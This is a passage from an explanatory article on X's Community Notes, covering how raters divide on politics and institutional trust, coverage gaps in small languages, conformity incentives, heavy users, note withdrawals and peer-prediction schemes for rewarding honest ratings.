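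Some of the notes corrected politicians, whose false posts professional fact-checkers could not flag under Meta's old rules. But many others added unnecessary context or gave an opinion, so agreement between raters did not guarantee that a published note was a fact-check. Because Meta still discloses only the notes it publishes, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of election notes were approved.

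### A second divide among raters

Elections divide raters along the left-right axis that the Community Notes algorithm already measures. Andreou and Sirivianos asked whether raters also disagree in ways this axis doesn't capture. Two people can vote for the same party and still differ on whether to trust a health agency, a newspaper or official statistics.

To find out, the researchers refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people, giving each rater and each note two viewpoint factors instead of one. An extra factor always helps a model match the ratings it was fitted to, so they tested predictions on held-back ratings from a smaller, later dataset. The typical prediction error, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.377 with no viewpoint factor, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor reduced the error by about a quarter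 as much as the first, and the third added almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the second factor gave no improvement.

The second factor could have reflected a note's topic rather than a lasting difference between raters. The researchers therefore removed all notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, estimated each rater's position from eight other topics, and used those positions to predict ratings on the two removed topics. The second factor cut the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID-19 and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first factor did (0.049 and 0.031). Raters' positions on unrelated topics therefore helped predict how they would judge a note about vaccines.

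Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 lie farthest out on it, while notes about immigration and cryptocurrency lie near the middle. This label is less certain than the existence of the axis, because they did not measure trust directly, and the second factor in the test with missing topics matched the one in the main analysis only weakly (a correlation of 0.26). Part of the axis may reflect differences between regions or languages.

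### What happens to notes that divide raters on trust

Whether X publishes a note is closely related to the note's position on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth that divided raters least by politics and sorted those notes into five groups by their distance from the middle of the second axis. X published 71.5% of the notes in the nearest group and 11.7% of those in the farthest. Without the minimum of 100 ratings, the rates were 45.8% and 2.7%, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of disagreement because the farthest notes also had fewer ratings.

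In an invented example, half of each party trusts institutions. All the trusting raters approve a note defending a vaccine, but only 10% of the distrustful ones do. 55% of every group approves a second, mediocre note.

| | Vaccine note | Mediocre note |
|---|---|---|
| Left, trusting | 100% | 55% |
| Left, distrustful | 10% | 55% |
| Right, trusting | 100% | 55% |
| Right, distrustful | 10% | 55% |
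| Approval in each party | 55% | 55% |
| Note intercept (with a baseline of 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Result | No verdict | No verdict |

A model with only a political axis cannot distinguish these notes. Each party gives both notes the same middling approval, so both look uncontroversial and not very helpful, even though one of them has strong support from people in both parties.

This does not prove that X should publish the vaccine note. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some notes at the far end may be less helpful on their merits. That group's note intercepts were lower in both the one-factor and two-factor models, so adding a factor alone would leave most of the notes unpublished. To publish them, X would also have to change its approval rule.

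X could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule and lower coverage further, or across either one, which would publish more notes. But under an either-divide rule, a purely partisan note could pass if trusting and distrustful members of the same party both liked it. X now publishes only 0.45% of notes that split raters by politics but not along the second divide. Publishing those notes would remove the protection against capture that the rule exists to provide. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open, and their evidence supports measuring the second divide more than it supports either new rule.

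Bouchaud and Ramaciotti take a more favorable view of the single axis. They estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament those users followed, a measure independent of the ratings. A user's position on the country's main political divide predicted fairly well whether notes on that user's posts would fall above or below zero on the axis. The average score was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also partly followed attitudes toward elites and institutions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti concluded that the algorithm reliably finds the main divide in each country.

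Both findings can be true, because a single axis can follow the main divide and still leave out another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether X's axis points in the right direction, while Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough. The results from Japan and Brazil suggest that where distrust of elites matters most, the algorithm combines it with left-right politics in a single number.

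### Small languages lack raters

In small languages, the main problem appears to be too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. But Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, about half the median for all notes, and notes with few ratings are rarely approved in any language. The researchers therefore calculated what each language's publication rate would be if its notes had the same distribution of rating counts as all notes.

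| Language | Median ratings per note | Actual publication rate | Adjusted publication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Arabic | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |

After the adjustment, the Greek shortfall disappears, and only Hindi remains below the worldwide rate among the ten languages studied. The agreement rule itself does not seem to disadvantage most small languages. The adjusted rates are approximate, though, because publishing a note brings it more readers and so more ratings, and because the researchers identified languages only by their scripts and accent marks.

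*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) covered 671,358 notes in 79 languages. An average of 13.72% of notes received a verdict in languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with 9.95% in languages with 100 to 999 notes. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes.

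The small number of notes partly explains that last result. If each note has an 8% chance of publication, roughly the average in the data, a language with ten notes has a 43% chance of having none published (0.92¹⁰), and 34 of the languages had ten notes or fewer. The more serious problem in such languages is that hardly anyone writes notes. Over ten months, contributors wrote fewer than 700 notes in Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and four other languages spoken in India, one of the countries where people post most on X. India had joined the program only in April 2024, and many Indian users write in English, so the count probably understates how many notes reach them.

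X has separate scoring models for groups of contributors outside the English-speaking world, partly to make up for their small numbers. These models do not seem to help Greek notes, since Andreou and Sirivianos found that none of the 149 published ones got its verdict from them.

### Three causes and their remedies

These cases suggest that a sound note can fail to get a verdict for three main reasons, each needing a different remedy: too few people rate it, the raters are deadlocked, or the model omits the divide that matters.

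Where there are too few raters, the remedy is to recruit more. Too few raters may be the most common problem, since more than half of undecided notes on X have too few ratings for approval. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting contributors in particular languages, and suggest that machine translation could let people rate notes written in a language they don't read. They advise against lowering the threshold for small languages, because a coordinated group needs fewer people to take control where there are few raters.

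Adding raters with the same mix of views will not end a deadlock, but better evidence might. In the United States, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X published 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers, well above the average, although fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle. The rate was 26.9% for right-leaning contributors and 17.6% for left-leaning ones, perhaps because a correction is more persuasive when it comes from an unexpected side. In Los Angeles, official records and a denial from a Trump administration prosecutor were not enough to end the deadlock.

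The remaining option for a deadlock is a judge from outside the rater pool. DiResta favors using professional fact-checkers alongside Community Notes, as do Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. This would raise coverage, but whoever picks the fact-checkers would gain some of the power that the agreement rule denies to each camp. That risk is smallest for claims that a public record can settle, such as how many votes a candidate received, and much greater for claims about whether a policy failed or who is to blame for a war.

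If the model omits a relevant divide, adding raters or an outside judge does not address the cause. X would have to measure the second divide, trust in institutions, and then decide whether a note has enough agreement when the parties agree on it but people who trust institutions and people who distrust them do not. That decision depends on the purpose of the rule, so better data alone cannot settle it.

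### Whether a missing note misleads readers

A reader who sees no note on a post can't tell whether nobody checked it, contributors found nothing wrong, or raters couldn't agree. Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that a missing warning can mislead readers. According to Andreou and Sirivianos's summary of the experiment, attaching warnings to some false headlines made false headlines without a warning look more accurate. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect.

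The higher the coverage, the more a missing note should reassure a reader. Suppose a reader thinks a post is equally likely to be true or false. At the rates in the Grok comparison (critical notes on 7% of false posts and 1.6% of true ones), a missing note should lower the chance that the post is false only from 50% to 49%. If X displayed notes on 90% of false posts, a missing note would lower the chance to about 9%. Readers who assume that coverage is high when it is low will trust posts without notes too much. Uneven coverage makes that mistake easier, because someone who often sees notes on scams may expect to see them as often on election rumors.

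Posts with undecided notes look more suspect than ordinary posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used an AI model to score how misleading posts were. The average score was 0.732 for posts with a displayed note, 0.716 for posts with only an undecided note, and 0.467 for posts with neither. On posts that people had already checked, the same model gave false posts an average of 0.873 and true ones 0.575. The posts with undecided notes are therefore probably a mixture of true and false, and publishing every undecided note would attach corrections to many posts that don't deserve them.

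The main argument for withholding contested notes, made by Baxter and colleagues, is that notes which readers find unfair could damage trust in all the others. There is good evidence that people trust the notes X displays now. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes research in which people, whatever their politics, found notes more trustworthy than plain labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers". But de la Fuente and colleagues attribute this advantage mainly to the explanation in the note, which a contested note would also contain. The comparison therefore does not show that readers would distrust a well-sourced note just because raters had disagreed about it.

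X could also tell readers when contributors have proposed a note but cannot agree on it, which would distinguish these posts from ones nobody has checked. But, as DiResta observes, a "No Consensus" label sounds like a lack of evidence, and on the Los Angeles posts it would have cast doubt on a vote count that anyone could look up.

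## Rater behaviour under Community Notes: conformity, heavy users and reversals

The examples so far assume that people rate a note according to what they think of it. The agreement rule depends on this, because approval from the opposing camp means little if its members approved for some other reason. Community Notes contributors have another reason, because their standing in the program depends partly on whether their ratings match the verdicts.

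### Rewards for matching the verdict

In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and could write notes only once the score reached five. According to Social Media Today, the score reflects how often a contributor's ratings helped identify notes that later received a verdict. The score rises when a rating matches the verdict and falls when a rating contradicts it. Contributors can also lose the ability to write notes if raters reject three of their last five.

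The 66% filter described earlier, which drops raters who too rarely match the verdicts, uses a separate score. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as (s − 10h)/t. Here t is the number of ratings the person made before the verdict was known, s is the number of those that matched it, and h is the number of notes the person rated helpful although other raters strongly agreed they were abusive. Someone who matched 36 of 50 verdicts and has an h of zero scores 72%. Rating one abusive note helpful would lower that to (36 − 10)/50 = 52%, so the filter would drop the person's ratings.

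Ratings on notes that never get a verdict don't affect the match rate. A contributor who wants to write notes therefore has a reason to rate uncontroversial notes and, on other notes, to guess what other people will accept. Even so, the program's own account, quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, credited the September requirement with a large improvement in average note quality.

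### Whether minority raters moved toward the majority

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Yeganeh Alimohammadi, Karissa Huang and colleagues looked for signs of conformity among raters. They refitted the basic rating model for every week from June 2022 to May 2023, each time using all ratings up to that week, and compared the results before and after October 1, 2022. They defined the minority as the raters on the less populated side of the inferred viewpoint axis.

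The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained also moved toward the middle. Their average distance from zero fell from 0.522 to 0.413, although the reported ranges around these averages overlap widely.

Viewpoint also predicted ratings less well after October 1. Among 1,202 contributors active both before and after that date, the correlation between their ratings and the product of the rater's and note's viewpoint factors fell from 0.792 to 0.525. A change this large was rare when the researchers randomly shuffled ratings between the two periods (p = 0.004).

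Notes on controversial topics also fell behind notes on other topics. The share of posts whose first note was eventually approved rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on topics the researchers classed as controversial, such as national politics and public health, and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Both shares rose because Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, but the gap between them widened by 8.8 percentage points in the first 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1).

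Controversial topics' share of the posts that received new notes also fell by 3.4 percentage points. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 points relative to the change among majority raters. Because the program was growing, the total number of notes and ratings on controversial topics may still have risen.

The topic labels are rough. The main classifier gave no topic to 64% of notes, and when the researchers compared it with two classifiers based on language models, all three agreed on only 11% of notes. But the results were similar when the researchers ignored topics and defined a controversial note as one with an extreme viewpoint factor.

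### How conformity would distort the scores

To explain these patterns, the researchers built a model in which contributors want to report their own opinion but also want to match the verdict they expect. The best compromise for such a contributor is:

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more controversial notes. Suppose a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.2 but expects the consensus to be 0.8. With ρ at 0.9, the contributor reports 0.26, close to an honest answer. With ρ at 0.5, they report 0.5, or "somewhat helpful".

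The researchers proved that if everyone is honest (ρ = 1), the estimated note intercepts approach their true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, at least some intercepts converge to wrong values, however many ratings come in. Conformity also makes minority raters appear closer to the majority than they are. In the model, a rater's estimated viewpoint is on average w × true viewpoint + (1 − w) × c, where c is a constant on the majority's side and w falls as people conform more. With w at 0.8 and c at 0.4, a minority rater whose true viewpoint is −0.5 appears at −0.32, and one at −0.08 appears at +0.016, on the majority's side.

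In an invented example, 20 members of each camp rate a note. All of camp A and five members of camp B find it helpful, so its intercept is about (100% + 25%)/2 − 0.3 = 0.33 and it gets no verdict. Suppose eight more members of camp B expect the note to be published and rate it helpful to protect their scores. Its intercept rises to about 0.53, and X publishes it. The camps appear to agree, although three-quarters of camp B still think the note is unhelpful. Conformity can therefore raise coverage while making each verdict less informative, much as shared mistakes do.

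The model shows how conformity would affect the scores. Conformity is an assumption of the model, so evidence that contributors do conform has to come from the ratings.

### Other explanations for the shift

The arrival of new contributors does not by itself explain the shift toward the majority. The researchers tracked contributors who were active before October 2022 separately from those who joined between October and January. Over those months, the early group moved 0.049 toward the majority on average, while the newcomers moved only 0.003 away from it. The share of contributors on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% in the early group and from 50.3% to 49.5% among newcomers. Because the newcomers were split almost evenly, their arrival should have raised the minority's overall share.

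The timing is a more serious problem for the causal claim. The September requirement applied only to new contributors until December 21, when, as BGR reported, Twitter extended it to everyone else. The early contributors whose rating behaviour changed were therefore exempt for most of the period, while the newcomers, who had to earn the right to write from the start, barely changed theirs. Newcomers may have conformed from their first rating, which would leave no later change to detect, and early contributors may have expected the requirement to be extended to them. Early contributors could also lose influence through the 66% filter, but that incentive probably predates September. The rules in Community Notes' documentation treat notes written before and after May 18, 2022 differently, which suggests that the program was already scoring matches by then.

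The researchers applied the same scoring code to every week, so a change in Twitter's code cannot have directly affected the estimates. When they repeated the analysis with a 2025 version of the code, they found a smaller drop in the minority's share of early contributors, from 30.8% to 27.8%. But viewpoint factors are relative positions, estimated from everyone's ratings together. If many new contributors join, the whole scale can shift, so early contributors may appear to move even if they rate notes the same way as before.

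Other events that autumn could have changed which posts people annotated and how they rated the notes. Twitter announced the new requirement together with plans to admit larger groups of contributors and show notes to more people. Poynter (2022) reported that notes became public across the United States in early October, shortly before Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company, and midterm elections followed in November. The relaxed definition of a helpful note could also have favored uncontroversial subjects, where more notes may have been just short of approval.

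The model's average squared error on ratings from the following week rose by 76% after the cutoff. The researchers treat this as further evidence of strategic behavior, but raters who all try to match the same expected verdict should become easier to predict, unless they are bad at guessing it. An influx of new raters and subjects is a simpler explanation.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* suggests why contested subjects might attract little activity even if raters faced no penalty for disagreeing. The harder a claim was to check, the more often raters complained that the note on it missed key points, while complaints about errors, weak sources or bias did not increase. Such claims take more work to rebut completely, which could explain a lasting shortage of notes and ratings, though not a sudden change in October unless the claims became harder to check.

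Some evidence still supports conformity. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors had already become less divided earlier in 2022, but among the 1,202 contributors in *Auditing the Auditors*, the link between viewpoint and rating was fairly stable until October and then weakened steadily. There is good evidence of a change among early contributors, but much weaker evidence that the September requirement caused it, because there was no comparable group unaffected by the other changes.

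### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

The researchers propose weighting raters by how closely their ratings fit the model's predictions, instead of scoring them by whether they match the verdict. Their method fits the usual model, calculates each rater's average squared error, and then refits the model, giving each rater a weight of one divided by that average.

Suppose a minority rater's ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 and a majority rater's by 0.3. Their weights are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.09 ≈ 11, so the minority rater counts nine times as much. This holds even if the minority rater often opposes the final verdict, because the prediction already accounts for the rater's viewpoint. Under the current filter, the same rater could lose all influence for opposing the verdict too often.

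The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier data. Compared with the standard model, the mean error was 5.7% lower and the median error was 28% lower, so typical predictions improved much more than the worst ones. The researchers expect that with better predictions, the system would need fewer ratings to reach a verdict on a note, which would raise coverage. However, the measured gain is in predicting ratings, and a system that predicts them well can still approve inaccurate notes.

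A predictable rater is also not necessarily careful. Someone who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is easy to predict and would receive a high weight. A partisan who occasionally supports a note from the other side because it is unusually good may look erratic and receive a lower weight. Rigid partisans still could not publish a note without support from the other side, but they would have more power to block one.

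The mathematical argument for the method assumes that people rate honestly, and the method's effect on their incentives is treated as a separate question. Peer prediction addresses that question by designing rewards that do not favor the answer the majority is expected to give.

### A fifth of raters supply most of the ratings

Conformity matters most among frequent raters. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. The most active 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings, averaging roughly 570 each, compared with 35 for everyone else. This concentration grew until 2023 and then leveled off.

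The researchers estimated these raters' politics from their ratings of notes on posts by people identifiable as Republicans or Democrats. They counted approval of a critical note on a Democrat's post as favoring Republicans and rejection as favoring Democrats, and did the reverse for notes on Republicans' posts. A rater's score is the number of ratings that favor Republicans minus the number that favor Democrats, divided by the total. Someone with 30 ratings that favor Republicans and 10 that favor Democrats scores (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5.

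Raters leaned slightly toward Democrats on average (−0.08). The most active tenth leaned toward Republicans and was more sharply divided. It scored 4.17 on a measure of the distance between the two political clusters, compared with 2.8 for the least active tenth; scores above 2 indicate distinct groups. Heavy users also returned to the same people's posts more often than expected by chance.

These scores describe how people rate notes, which may not reflect party loyalty. If a fair-minded person mostly saw accurate corrections of Republicans' posts and approved them, the method would classify that person as strongly Democratic. Scores based on few ratings are also noisier, which may blur the clusters among less active raters.

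Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the heaviest users. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes, or 3%, lost their approval. Removing 10,000 people, about 0.8% of all raters, changed the rejections most. Of the notes rejected in the original run or the new one, 69% were rejected in both.

Part of this instability comes from losing a large number of ratings, whoever made them. Removing the same number at random would show how much of it depends on the heavy users themselves. The reruns also allowed old notes to change status, whereas X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks. The result still shows that coverage depends on a few very active people, because thousands of notes would have lacked enough agreement without them. It does not show that heavy users from one party can publish whatever they like, since the algorithm also looks for support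 from the other side.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps collecting ratings after it publishes a note and withdraws the note if the score falls too far. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes from the program's worldwide expansion in December 2022 to July 2024. X published 43,782 of them (10.0%) and later withdrew 13,202 of those (30.2%). If none of the withdrawn notes returned, 7.0% of proposed notes were published and stayed up.

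The odds of withdrawal were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, about 17% higher for notes on health, and 31% lower for notes on science. Notes were also more likely to be withdrawn if they were on posts by verified users, or on posts by left-leaning rather than right-leaning users.

Publishing a note brings in new raters. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before each note appeared with the four hours after. The number of ratings immediately rose by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes X later withdrew. Surprisingly, the withdrawn notes also had the larger increase in net support, measured as helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones.

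The opposition came from a small group. The researchers classed raters as similar to the note's author, dissimilar or in between, based on how their past ratings compared with the author's. Dissimilar raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings around publication. When a note appeared, net support fell among dissimilar raters but rose in the other two groups, and the fall was several times larger for notes that X later withdrew. A note can therefore become more popular overall and still lose its approved status, because the algorithm requires support from both sides.

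When the researchers reran the algorithm without the dissimilar raters, withdrawn notes gained the most in estimated helpfulness. They conclude that withdrawal has more to do with polarized rating than with note quality. The rerun is weak evidence for that, because removing a note's opponents will usually raise its score, whether or not they were right. Dissimilar raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality websites, which is stronger evidence, though a note can misuse a good source. The study does not separate sincere disagreement from partisan or organized voting.

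Some withdrawals would happen even if nobody changed how they rated. The algorithm checks notes repeatedly, so a mediocre note can pass the threshold if it happens to get favourable early ratings, then fall back as more people rate it. Withdrawing such a note corrects the mistake of publishing it too early. In 2023, X changed its scoring to make published notes more stable and, according to Social Media Today, expected to show fewer notes as a result. A stricter threshold prevents some reversals but reduces coverage.

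### How many helpful notes the algorithm misses

Real data cannot show exactly how many good notes the algorithm fails to publish, because nobody knows the true quality of every note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, generated ratings with the algorithm's own formula, and compared the algorithm's decisions with those it would have made had it known the true values.

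| Simulated conditions | Helpful notes left unpublished |
|---|---|
| Every rater rates every note, with no polarization | 1.3% |
| Realistic numbers of ratings, with no polarization | 30–40% |
| Realistic numbers of ratings, with biased raters | Over 40% |
| Realistic numbers of ratings, with large differences in leniency | Over 80% at the extreme |

Each note had 2,000 ratings in the ideal simulation but an average of 92 in the realistic ones, spread as unevenly as on X. Having too few ratings per note probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows, although note quality also varied more in the realistic simulations. Many helpful notes would therefore go unpublished even if raters were honest and unpolarized. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes, disagreeing along a single dimension, so real raters may be harder to interpret.

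The algorithm made the opposite mistake, publishing unhelpful notes, less often, and it rarely published more than 20% of them. But when most notes are unhelpful, publishing even a small share of them can leave readers with more bad notes than good ones. If only 300 of 10,000 notes deserve publication, and the algorithm publishes 40% of those and 5% of the rest, readers see 120 good notes and 485 bad ones. In the simulations, when notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of published notes fell short of the true standard, partly because that standard excludes notes that are too one-sided. Most of the precision checks on real notes described earlier had better results, but they cover only a few subjects.

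Truong and colleagues also found that small coordinated groups can affect which notes are published.

### Blocking a verdict and forcing one

Compared with a majority vote, the agreement rule makes it harder for one camp to publish a note on its own and easier for one camp to leave a note undecided by opposing it, because even a camp with far fewer raters can withhold the agreement that a note needs. Many of the withdrawn notes fit this pattern because they lost their approval while their overall support was growing.

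Rewarding raters for matching the final verdict weakens the protection against a majority forcing notes through. If minority raters approve a note because they expect it to win, the majority's view can prevail even though the rule requires approval from both sides. The incentives therefore matter as much as the formula, because a platform that penalizes raters for disagreeing may produce some of the agreement it requires.

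Blocking mainly lowers coverage, but it can also make the published notes one-sided. Suppose contributors write 100 accurate corrections of posts from each camp. Camp A blocks 20 of the corrections aimed at its own side, and camp B blocks 80 of those aimed at its side. X then publishes 80 corrections of camp A's posts and 20 of camp B's. Every published note is accurate and has support from both camps, so precision is 100%, yet readers would conclude that camp A makes four times as many false claims. The imbalance in blocking would be visible only if coverage were measured separately for each camp's posts.

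## Peer prediction: rewarding honest ratings without an answer key

X rewards contributors for matching the final verdict, which gives them a reason to guess what other people will say. A platform would rather reward accuracy, but that requires an answer key, and platforms rely on raters mostly where no key exists. Peer prediction is a family of methods that instead score a rater by how informative their report is about other raters' reports, using formulas meant to reward honesty. The reward can be money, points or status.

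### Why paying for agreement rewards the popular answer

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, pays a rater 1 for matching another rater's report on the same item and 0 otherwise. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the ESP Game, in which players label images and score when their labels match.

Suppose 90% of the AI answers in a pool are sound, and raters judge soundness correctly 80% of the time. A rater judges one answer unsound. Because unsound answers are rare, the answer still has a 69% chance of being sound, and there is a 62% chance that another honest rater will call it sound. The rater therefore earns 0.62 on average for saying "sound" and only 0.38 for honestly saying "unsound".

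Raters can score even higher without reading the answers. If everyone says "sound" every time, everyone earns 1, while two honest raters match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Every unsound answer would then be approved. In a politically lopsided pool, the popular rating may just be the larger camp's.

### Treating a rating as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the method that gave peer prediction its name, and published it in a journal the following year. The rater still reports only "sound" or "unsound". The system then works out what someone who honestly held that opinion would expect another rater to say, and scores that expectation against the other rater's actual report:

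score = R(forecast implied by the rater's report, other rater's report)

R is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true probabilities. A common one is 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the other rater says "sound" and 0 if not.

In the same pool, a report of "unsound" counts as a 62% forecast that the other rater will say "sound", and a report of "sound" counts as a 78% forecast. A rater who thinks the answer is unsound now scores 0.763 on average for saying so and 0.735 for saying "sound". The gap is small, but the designer can scale up all the scores until it outweighs the effort of reading carefully.

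The method requires the designer to know in advance how raters' opinions are correlated, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes. It also requires that each opinion change what a rater expects others to say. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

The weakness is that other equilibria exist. If everyone says "sound" without reading, each rater scores 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 when everyone is honest. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is unavoidable when two raters judge one item with two possible answers and report only their opinions. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) modifies the method so that honesty earns a higher reward than any other equilibrium. But it still requires full knowledge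 of how opinions are distributed, according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020).

### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without that knowledge. Each rater gives an opinion and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. High scores go to answers that are "more common than collectively predicted". In the standard form, an answer earns

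log(actual share of raters giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Raters also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

This works because people's own opinions affect what they expect from others. In the same pool, raters who think an answer is unsound expect 38% of others to agree, while raters who think it is sound expect only 22% to call it unsound. If the answer really is unsound, 80% of raters say so, though the average prediction is only 34%. If it is sound, 20% call it unsound, slightly below the average prediction of 24%. A rater who privately thinks the answer is unsound therefore earns 0.13 on average for saying "unsound" and −0.31 for saying "sound", despite expecting to be in the minority.

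The raters must share an understanding of how opinions are distributed, but the designer doesn't need to know the distribution. Honest rating is then the equilibrium that pays raters the most. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that this guarantee requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit, which is impractical when each item gets only a few ratings. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for predictions is cumbersome and that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

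Opposing camps may also lack the shared understanding that the method assumes. Suppose camp A makes up 60% of the raters and approves every answer that flatters it. If everyone predicts 60% approval, approving these answers earns log(0.6/0.6) = 0, so predictable partisanship brings no reward. But if the raters predict only 50%, each approval earns log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. The method then rewards camp A because the raters misjudged its size, whether or not the answers are sound.

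### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh used several items to separate careful agreement from blind agreement. In the simplest version of their method, two raters both judge item a, one of them also judges item b, and the other judges item c:

score = (1 if they match on a, otherwise 0) − (1 if one's report on b matches the other's on c, otherwise 0)

Two raters who always say "sound" match on the shared item, but their ratings of different items also match, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Random guessing also averages zero. The general version estimates chance agreement from more items. If the first rater says "sound" on 70% of other items and the second on 60%, it subtracts 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

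If two honest raters are each right with probability p, and a share s of the answers in the pool is sound, the raters earn 2(2p − 1)²s(1 − s) on average. With p at 0.8, that is 0.18 when half the answers are sound but only 0.06 when 90% are. Payments therefore have to be larger where problems are rare.

The method assumes that there are two possible answers, and that raters are right more than half the time when they make an effort, can't tell items apart before reading them, and don't know whom the system will compare them with. Under these conditions, making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium rewards raters more, even if some raters are more skilled than others. The designer doesn't need to know how skilled the raters are or how common sound answers are.

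Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, when one rater gives a 1, both a 1 and a 2 become more likely from another rater. If only exact matches count, raters can earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2. The researchers examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition that rules out this strategy held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

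Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of reports x and y, it uses

Δ(x, y) = P(x and y on the same item) − P(x) × P(y)

Reports x and y count as a match if Δ is positive, meaning they occur together more often than by chance. The score is again matches on a shared item minus matches on different items. The designer needs to know only which pairs have a positive Δ, and can estimate this from the reports if there are many items. No combination of strategies then scores higher than honesty, and a rater who ignores the items always scores lower than an honest one.

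Political raters can break two of the mechanism's assumptions. The first is that raters care only about their payment, unlike someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers (an example from Shnayder and colleagues). The second is that the same reports tend to occur together for every pair of raters. In a pool divided into camps A and B, approval from one member of A may make approval more likely from another member of A but less likely from a member of B.

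### Pairing raters across camps

A natural response is to compare each rater only with members of the opposing camp. Suppose that in a new pool of AI answers, half are sound and, independently of soundness, half favor camp A and half favor camp B. Honest raters judge soundness correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and everyone can easily see which camp an answer favors.

| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Score |
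|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same camp, both approving whatever favors their side | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opposing camps, each approving whatever favors its own side | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| One honest rater and one who follows slant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Opposing camps, both approving whatever favors camp A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two partisans from the same camp earn almost three times as much as two honest raters, so random pairing would favor the larger camp. If camp A has 60% of the raters and everyone votes for their own side, camp A's members earn 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 on average, while camp B's members lose 0.10. A member of camp B could earn 0.10 instead by approving whatever favors camp A.

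Pairing raters across camps removes the incentive to side with one's own camp, because opposed partisans both score −0.50. But it also creates an incentive to side with the other camp. If all of camp A votes by slant, a member of camp B scores 0 for rating honestly and 0.50 for copying camp A.

Honesty earns a rater the most only if enough of the opposing camp is honest. If a share h of camp A is honest and the rest favor their own side, a member of camp B earns 0.18h for honesty and 0.50(1 − h) for copying camp A's slant. Honesty earns more when h is above about 74%. Cross-camp pairing can therefore help keep two mostly honest camps honest, but it may not make an already partisan pool honest.

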